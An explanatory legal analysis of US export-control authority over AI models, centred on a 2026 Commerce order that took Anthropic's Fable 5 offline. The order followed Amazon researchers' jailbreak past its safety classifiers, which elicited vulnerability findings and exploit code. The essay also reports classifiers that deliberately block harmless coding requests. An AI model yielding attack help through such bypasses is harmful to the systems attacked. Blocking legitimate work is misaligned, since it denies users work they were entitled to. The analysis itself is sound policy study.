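# Using export controls to force a deployed AI model to be patched or withdrawn: legal authority, precedents and limits

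## How export controls work

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign persons. A letter dated June 12, 2026 (the June 12 letter), from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to the AI company Anthropic, raised the practical question of whether a government can also use export controls to make a company patch or withdraw an AI model already in use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had applied export controls to a specific frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

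### Purposes and agencies

Under the policy Congress set in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the US may use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on its economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for two purposes. The first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US national security, and the second is to further US foreign policy or meet international obligations. The policy also lists other purposes, including keeping items out of weapons programs, terrorism, threatening foreign military projects and deliberate attacks on critical infrastructure. The infrastructure purpose is the closest to the concern that an AI model could help people break into computer systems. The list does not include product safety for domestic users. Congress also recognized that controls imposed by one country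 alone are generally less effective at keeping items from end users when those items are widely available from foreign sources.

Several agencies administer U.S. export controls under several statutes. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes balancing security and export competitiveness as a problem that Congress and the executive branch have faced for decades. The State Department licenses arms, defined as the articles and services on the U.S. Munitions List. The Treasury administers sanctions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy control nuclear equipment and know-how. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls dual-use items, which are civilian items with military uses. BIS may also control any other item that warrants it, even a purely civilian one, if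 no other agency controls it exclusively, according to the introductory rule reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website of customs regulations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). In the act, Congress told the President to control exports of items within US jurisdiction and gave the Secretary of Commerce, whose department acts through BIS, the powers to carry out those controls. The regulations are older than the act, and BIS had kept them in force under an emergency-powers statute. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines the EAR to include both those older rules and whatever BIS has issued since. In *Part 734*, the part of the EAR on scope, BIS explains that its rules reflect how much of its statutory authority it has used, not the limits of that authority. An order from BIS can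 therefore exceed what Congress granted, or it can fail to fit the rules that BIS wrote under the grant.

### An ordinary case

Suppose a firm in Ohio wants to sell encryption software to a telephone company abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, it may do so without a license unless the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require one. To find out whether they do, the firm works through a series of questions, which Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) reproduces as a one-page chart. The chart has four possible outcomes: the EAR do not apply, no license is necessary, a license exception covers the sale, or the firm must apply for a license.

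The firm first asks whether its product is an item subject to the EAR. An item is a commodity, a piece of software or technology, and "technology" here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a thing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the scope of the EAR to include nearly every item inside the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. The most important exclusion for software is that BIS generally does not control software its maker has already published. The rules for encryption are stricter. A printed book of encryption source code (the text of a program as people write and read it) is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk generally is. The Ohio firm sells its product and has published nothing, so the EAR apply, though that alone does not mean it needs a license.

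Next the firm looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each kind of sensitive item a classification number. Much encryption software is classified as 5D002. Under BIS's *Part 732*, the firm may classify the product itself, but a mistake does not excuse it from a required license. If in doubt, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. The list entry gives the reasons for the control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and a separate Country Chart shows which destinations require a license for each reason. An X on the chart means that the exporter needs a license, unless the sale meets the terms of a license exception, which is a standing permission in the rules. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, for which the Country Chart requires no license.

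An exporter can still need a license because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do, even for EAR99 goods. Under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance, the recipient "cannot be a bad end-user" and the use cannot be a bad one. If the Ohio firm knows that the telephone company is a front for Russian military intelligence, it needs a license whether or not the product is on the control list. BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter, telling it that it now needs a license for a stated item, destination or recipient. The June 12 letter was an is-informed letter.

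The transaction must also be an export, or a later movement of the item between or within foreign countries. Sending software out of the United States in any manner is an export. For encryption software, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also counts putting a program where people abroad can download it, unless the firm takes adequate precautions. An export can also happen inside the United States. If a firm shows controlled source code or technology to an engineer in its own office who is a foreign person, it has made a "release", which BIS treats as a deemed export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident nor otherwise protected, for example as a refugee. The term also covers entities not organized under US law. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code,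 the machine-readable form in which most customers receive a program. Passing software to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export, even if the software is dangerous.

If the firm needs a license, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The agency's *Part 750* gives it 90 days to decide or send the case to the President, not counting several kinds of delay, including talks with the applicant about changes. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review the application, and a disagreement among them can go through three interagency bodies to the President. An approval covers only the items, uses and parties the firm described. It may carry conditions, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

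Before BIS denies a license application, it must write to the applicant with the legal basis for its decision, as much of its reasoning as national security allows, and any modifications or restrictions that would let it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final unless BIS tells the applicant by the 45th day after the notice that it has changed its decision. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. The modifications BIS invites are to the application, meaning the terms of a particular transaction, but the seller can also offer to change the product.

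It is a violation to ship without a required license or to break a condition of a license that BIS has granted. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets the maximum civil fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* now puts the fixed figure at $374,474. That amount dates from 2025 and still applies in 2026 because, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains, a government shutdown left no consumer price data for October 2025, and the federal budget office concluded that it could not calculate an increase. A firm that makes an unlicensed sale worth $5 million therefore risks a civil fine of up to $10 million. The Secretary may also revoke the firm's licenses and bar it from exporting controlled items, after notice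 and the opportunity for a hearing.

Willful violations are crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764* also allows the agency to temporarily deny a person's export privileges when the public interest requires this to prevent an imminent violation.

### What an AI company provides

The Ohio firm gives its customer a copy of a program, but an AI company often gives its customers no copy of its model, and this difference matters at almost every step above. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, or design, they make up the entire working model, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, people use the model over the internet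 while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send prompts and receive answers but never see the weights or the source code. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so copies are soon on machines the developer does not control.

Providers of hosted models usually put safeguards around them. A common one is a safety classifier, a separate program (often a smaller AI model) that screens prompts or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category, such as requests for help in attacking a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A provider that learns of one can issue a patch, a change to the model or its safeguards that fixes the defect while keeping the model on the market. Retraining the classifier counts as a patch even if the main model's weights don't change. The provider can also withdraw the model, which means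 ending or suspending access after it is already in use. A company that hosts its model can patch or withdraw it for every customer at once, because it holds the only copies in use, but it cannot do either to copies of an open-weight model that other people have already made.

### Three powers

Officials worried about a jailbreak might want to keep the model from foreign recipients or withdraw it from everyone, including Americans. Or they might be willing to let people everywhere keep using it, provided its maker repairs it. These goals require different legal powers, but they are easy to confuse because a single order can seem to achieve all three.

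ECRA expressly grants the power to keep controlled items from foreign recipients. The U.S. Code lists sixteen things that the Secretary of Commerce is to do under the act. The Secretary keeps a list of controlled items, prohibits unauthorized exports (including "to foreign persons in the United States"), requires licenses, attaches conditions to them, suspends or revokes them, and may inform one person by specific notice that an export needs a license. None of the sixteen is a power to recall a product from American users or to order a manufacturer to fix one. The same section later mentions "repair" in a passage on nuclear devices, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, but as something that Americans need a license to help with.

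Two entries in the list offer thin support for a domestic recall. One lets the Secretary impose conditions on US persons in connection with licenses, and a condition could in principle concern how a product works. The other, a catch-all at the end, allows any other action that is necessary to carry out the act and not otherwise prohibited by law. But the act is about items reaching foreign recipients and Americans' support for certain foreign weapons and military or intelligence programs. Congress also listed powers as modest as appointing technical advisory committees and keeping the public informed of policy changes, so it would probably have listed a power as drastic as a recall if it had meant to grant one.

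In practice, though, export controls can have domestic effects. A provider that cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to shut everyone out to be sure of obeying an order about foreigners. Greenberg Traurig observed that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and did not try to sort them by nationality. An agency that can withhold a license can also tell the applicant what change to the product would secure one. Officials might take this route because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests, Commerce may have only one-off, private directives to use unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. A withdrawal or patch obtained this way would be the company's response to a license requirement, not to a legal order to withdraw or repair the model.

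## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and took both offline that Friday. In the weeks that followed, Lutnick sent the company three letters. The first imposed a license requirement on both models, the second exempted a list of trusted recipients of Mythos 5, and the third lifted the requirement altogether. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Most public information about the letters comes from reporters who saw copies, and most information about the defect comes from Anthropic or unnamed officials.

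### The release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's account of the episode, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use Mythos models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. By June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the program, according to Wingrove and Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

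Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Its safety classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity and biology, and when they block one, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, which it calls the "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones would get through. At launch the company told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus, and that it expected to block some benign requests at first.

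The government knew about the release in advance. People close to Anthropic told reporters that the company had notified officials several times, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the company's stronger claim that it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. No law required approval. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government and expressly disclaimed any mandatory license. Officials still regarded Fable 5 as the first test of that order, and several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had told Anthropic so.

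Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed the military to use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The two sides also disagreed about who should have access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. By the Post's account, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials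 were worried about who was receiving the technology, the usual concern of export law, before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

### The Amazon report

The jailbreak came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model also produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan.

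According to people familiar with Amazon, the report reached the government a little later and partly by chance. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every frontier model worried him, including those of other companies. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who gave a different origin for the report, saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. At least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

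It is unclear how much the government checked for itself. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, which tests frontier models. S&P Global's (2026) report on the hearing also quotes him as saying that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for license applications. An unnamed US official has said that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention. Officials had about a day between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, so any tests of the reported jailbreak in that time must have been quick, although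 CAISI may already have known the model from pre-release work.

### The calls of June 12

The two sides disagree about almost everything except that officials phoned Anthropic on Friday, June 12, before sending the letter, and that the company did not take Fable 5 down when officials asked.

By the administration's account, officials tried persuasion first. One told Axios that they spoke with Anthropic for hours early that Friday but could not get it to pull the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, wrote on X the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government then issued the export control "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of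 the post, in which Sacks presents this secondhand account as what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government. Politico's White House sources, as relayed by Nolan, also called the controls a last resort and said that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix a problem. The two sides also dispute whether anyone could reach Amodei. A senior official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15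 minutes.

These accounts may be compatible. Anthropic could have refused to withdraw Fable 5 but been willing to patch it, and an official who heard Amodei argue that the jailbreak was minor might well have taken that as a refusal to do either. But if the deadline was 90 minutes, the demand could only have been for withdrawal, because Anthropic later needed more than two weeks of work with government testers to produce a patch they would accept. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick when the department first raised its concerns, and whether it gave the developer the facts behind them and a chance to fix the problem.

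The 90-minute figure comes from the telephone call. The letter came later in the afternoon and took effect at once. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, incorrectly treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick telephoned Amodei on June 12, at Trump's direction, to say that the issue needed a fast solution and that a letter was on its way. Amodei read the letter that night, realized that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and called back. Lutnick told him that this was the goal. The account comes from only one unnamed US official, but that official was on the government's side and had no obvious reason to invent it. If it is accurate, the department used a license requirement to get the models withdrawn, and the worldwide shutdown was not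 an accidental result of trying to keep them from foreigners.

### The June 12 letter

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The longest published extract is in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick told the company that "until further notice" it must apply for an individually validated license before any export (including deemed exports), reexport or in-country transfer of the models. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He explained how to apply and warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance.

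The letter's stated reason was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Freifeld and Shepardson reported for Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick relied on a power in ECRA over emerging technologies and on a rule in the EAR about military intelligence. Bloomberg's reporters found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. None of the published passages mentions a jailbreak, a patch or a withdrawal, or indicates that Fable 5 had a defect or what would count as fixing it.

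Anthropic announced the order the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and described it as a ban on access by any "foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick's letter used the term "foreign person", which is narrower because the EAR definition excludes lawful permanent residents. A French engineer in San Francisco with a green card is a foreign national but not a foreign person. The letter did not require a license to give her the model, although the company's statement implies that it did. Some reports narrowed the permitted group further, to US citizens. In other respects the letter was broader than the statement, since the EAR term also covers companies organized abroad, and the words "any destination worldwide" would cover an American customer in Paris. The Commerce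 Department also used the terms loosely, as Lutnick's second letter refers to "foreign national employees".

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality or immigration status in real time. Since the order took effect immediately, the company suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available. With working identity checks, the company could in principle have kept serving Americans in the United States, and the letter would not have achieved what Lutnick reportedly wanted. The shutdown of a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people therefore depended on the lack of such checks at sign-up. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, soon sued to have the order set aside.

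### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials judged the severity of the jailbreak by the capabilities that the safeguards were meant to block. Sacks argued that only Fable 5's guardrails separated a consumer product from the hacking abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had lobbied to have regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a way around them was almost certainly serious. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and the five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. When reporters asked why the government had not acted against competing models with similar weaknesses, an official told Axios that those models did not exceed the capability level Mythos had set.

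In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It wrote that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Anthropic now classes the Amazon technique as minor because the answer it produced, which the classifiers should have blocked, fell within the safety margin, where the company blocks routine defensive work as a precaution.

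Anthropic later tested this claim on other models. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 demonstrated an exploit in only one case, and all eight of the other models Anthropic listed, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. These results, which are Anthropic's own, are good evidence that the examples in the Amazon report gave attackers no new capability, but weaker evidence about what the same prompting technique might have drawn from Fable 5 on a harder target, which was what worried officials. Anthropic responds that the technique gave access to only one kind of behavior and exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

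Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders normally ask, and every AI model should be able to answer them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

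Officials also gave reasons for the order that no patch to the model could have addressed. *Scoop*, the Axios article that first reported the letter, cited an official who said on the night of June 12 that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Sacks, by contrast, wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on general release as soon as the company had fixed it. In the first days, therefore, Anthropic could not be sure whether a patch would be enough.

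### The patch

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had stalled by Tuesday, and cite press reports that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass. Many specialists believe that no developer knows how to build such guardrails, and Anthropic had written the same when it launched Fable 5.

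The US official who told Axios about Lutnick's call also described the talks. According to the official, Anthropic arrived wanting to prove that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the NSA told the company the changes were not good enough, and it made more. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went line by line through the model's behavior under stress with government specialists, and the agency heads approved the result one after another.

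The result was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognize and block the behavior in the Amazon report. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases and that in the rest, the model may give information too thin to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The patch changed the safeguards around the model, and Anthropic does not mention any change to the model's weights in its account.

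Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the company gave no rate for these extra false alarms. The 95% figure from the launch describes the old safeguards, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5 now falls back to Opus. The false alarms affect programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak, including Americans, and Anthropic has promised to keep refining the classifier to reduce them.

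The 99% figure measures the classifier against only one known technique. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind it or a comparable figure for techniques the classifier had not been trained to catch. The company still expects people to find new jailbreaks of Fable 5, most of them minor. Officials had reportedly first asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they settled for one that blocks the reported bypass nearly every time.

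CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is public only through Anthropic, which writes that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane repeats the phrase as the center's independent finding, but takes it from Anthropic's announcement. This opinion seems at odds with the official's account that CAISI found the first changes inadequate. Both could be true, since testers may consider a safeguard very strong by industry standards and still want it stronger for this model. But if CAISI considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, the case for withdrawing Fable 5 from all users looks weaker.

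### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Lutnick's second letter, dated Friday, June 26, was addressed to Tom Brown rather than Amodei. It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" without a license. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption covered foreign national employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. He kept the power to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirement "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

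Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. This sequence makes sense as export control, because the department knew who would receive Mythos 5 and could approve those recipients one by one, as it does with ordinary license applications. It could not do that for the millions of people who use Fable 5, so for them it had to rely on safeguards instead. The sequence is odd if the order was about a defect in safeguards, because the jailbreak had only made Fable 5 behave a little more like Mythos 5.

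The third letter, on June 30, ended the license requirement for both models, 18 days after Lutnick had imposed it. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter for The New York Times, quote him as writing that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks. In the closing paragraph, which Spencer Fane reproduces, he again reserved the right to reconsider. The department may revisit "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances change or Anthropic does not keep its commitments. The firm notes that the letter sets no criteria for this decision and has no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

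Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 returned more slowly. The June 30 letter had removed the license requirement for every recipient, yet Anthropic wrote the same day that it was still coordinating with the government about access to Mythos 5 for the other members of Project Glasswing, both domestic and foreign. The government therefore kept some influence over these partners' access after the legal requirement ended.

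### What Anthropic promised

The letters record fewer commitments than Anthropic announced, and in vaguer terms. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick noted only that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. According to the June 30 letter, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the same three commitments, based on Reuters' reading of the letter.

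In its own announcement that day, the company went into more detail:

- For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government early access before a broad release, so that officials can test both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- When someone finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also share its reports on threats before publishing them.
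- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It had been cooperating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so the order can't have prompted everything on the list. Separately, the company began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic would presumably score the Amazon technique low on the first measure, given its tests on weaker models.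 No such scale existed on June 12, when officials and the company argued by phone about whether the jailbreak was serious.

Only the commitments in the letter are tied to Lutnick's threat to reimpose the license requirement. Anthropic's most consequential promise was probably early access for government testers, but the letter includes it at most by implication, under "protocols and standards". The status of the new classifier is also uncertain, because Lutnick credited the company with steps it had already taken, but none of the three recorded commitments mentions keeping a particular safeguard in place. If Anthropic loosened the classifier to reduce false alarms for programmers and the old technique worked again, the department could argue that the company had failed to address a security risk. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the two sides agreed on anything more specific. Lutnick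 was satisfied by September, when he told Axios' Mike Allen that Anthropic had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

### GPT-5.6

In the same month, the government got OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to hold back a model by asking. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, while the administration worked out how to test new models for security, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it opened a preview to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a small group at the government's request. It also objected that such a process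 should not become "the long-term default", in a passage quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

CAISI then tested the model further, while technical experts from OpenAI stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration dropped its restrictions after this testing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8. The general release followed a day later. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials.

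The government got much the same things from OpenAI as from Anthropic, including a list of approved recipients, government tests and changes by the developer before a wide release. It got them without a published license requirement and before the public had the model, so nobody lost a service they were already using. A request may therefore be enough when a company is willing to cooperate. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic had gone offline, and had good reason to wonder what would follow a refusal. A person familiar with the June 12 order had already described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did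 not follow the formally voluntary path in the June executive order.

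## Whether an AI model is an item that export law covers

Lutnick's first letter required a license for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in the Harvard Law Review essay. BIS can require a license only for an item, meaning a commodity, software or technology, so the order depended on a model being one of these. The models did not have to be on the Commerce Control List, because the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited covers any item subject to the EAR, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

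The EAR define commodities as articles, materials and supplies other than software and technology. A model is therefore not a commodity, and would have to be covered as software or technology. With a hosted model, either term might apply to the weights, the source code, the whole running system, or the answers it gives.

### Weights and source code

The EAR define software as a collection of one or more "programs", and a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" on a computer. Model weights fit this definition badly because they are numbers, which do nothing until a separate program reads them and does the arithmetic. The weights alone are data, although an engineer could argue, perhaps rightly, that they determine the model's behavior far more than the program does and that the two together are plainly software.

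Model weights fit the definition of technology much better. The EAR define technology as "information necessary" for, among other things, the development, production or use of an item. The information can be electronic. Weights are information, and nobody can run Fable 5 without them. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein called them "the cleanest fit" for export control in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay likewise concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

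The best-supported reading of "item" covers the model's weights, but a control on weights would have left Fable 5 online with its jailbreak. Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers, so, as Rozenshtein points out, the control would not restrict ordinary users. It would restrict access to the weights for Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic would also need a license to send a copy of the weights to a data center abroad.

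Source code fits the definitions most easily. The EAR describe it as "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into a form that machines execute. Developers write such code to train a model, run it across many chips and pass prompts through its classifiers. The deemed-export rule also expressly covers source code. But someone who has the code without the weights has only an untrained model, and Fable 5's users never saw any of the code. In public accounts of the dispute, no official complained that source code was at risk.

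### The running model

Officials wanted the whole system offline, meaning the weights, the code that runs them and the safeguards around them, working together on a server. The law firm Mayer Brown says Commerce's claim of jurisdiction over an AI model as an item is novel. The firm writes that if the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time the department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

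The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" among the forms that information can take, along with blueprints and formulae. Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before systems like Fable 5 existed. In that list, it most naturally means an engineering model, such as a scale model of a wing.

Classifying the running system as software avoids this problem but creates another. The programs on Anthropic's servers run as object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover. If the model were software in that form, Anthropic could have given it to a foreign engineer in San Francisco without a license, yet Lutnick's letter expressly covered deemed exports. That part of the letter therefore has an effect only if the model is technology, or if Commerce meant its source code. Even then, Commerce would have to show that a person who only sends prompts receives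 the technology, which is a separate dispute about hosted access.

### "Necessary" and "required"

Export law always defines technology in relation to an item. A drawing of a valve counts as technology because someone needs it to make the valve. The statute, ECRA, defines technology to include any information, in physical form or not, that is "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item. According to Mayer Brown, the regulations, known as the EAR, use "required" instead of "necessary".

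The EAR's general definition of technology also uses "necessary", as Rozenshtein's quotation from it shows, so the contrast is less neat. "Required" is a separate defined term that BIS uses in many entries on the control list. It covers only the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that makes an item controlled. For example, if BIS controls a machine tool because it cuts very precisely, instructions for wiring its motor may be necessary to build the tool, but only the know-how behind the precision is "required".

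The stricter word would make it hard to treat a general-purpose model as technology for cyberattacks. Fable 5 may help someone write an attack program, but so does a compiler, which turns source code into object code. Commerce would have to show that the model supplies whatever makes the attack program a controlled item. "Necessary" would be easier to meet, but Commerce would still have to show that the model is more than useful. Anthropic's tests on other models suggest that Commerce could not show this for the exploit in the Amazon report, though it might for harder attacks.

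According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify any item for which the two models were necessary or required. Without such an item, nobody could use the letter to apply either test. An exporter normally classifies technology by asking what it helps to make or run, and a court reviewing the classification would have to ask the same thing.

Commerce could answer that the item is the model itself. That argument works for the weights, which are information needed to use the model, much as a manual is technology for the machine it describes. It fails for the model as a whole, which cannot be information necessary for its own use. Commerce could also rely on the statute, where the word "include" suggests that Congress did not mean the definition to be exhaustive. But Lutnick also relied on a rule in the EAR, whose definition BIS wrote, so an order could be within the statute and still not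 fit the agency's own regulations.

### The answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggested a different link to a controlled item. The EAR cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. If a model's answer contains information necessary to develop or use such an item, the answer itself is arguably technology. This theory also avoids the problem of hosted access, because users receive the model's answers even if they never see its weights.

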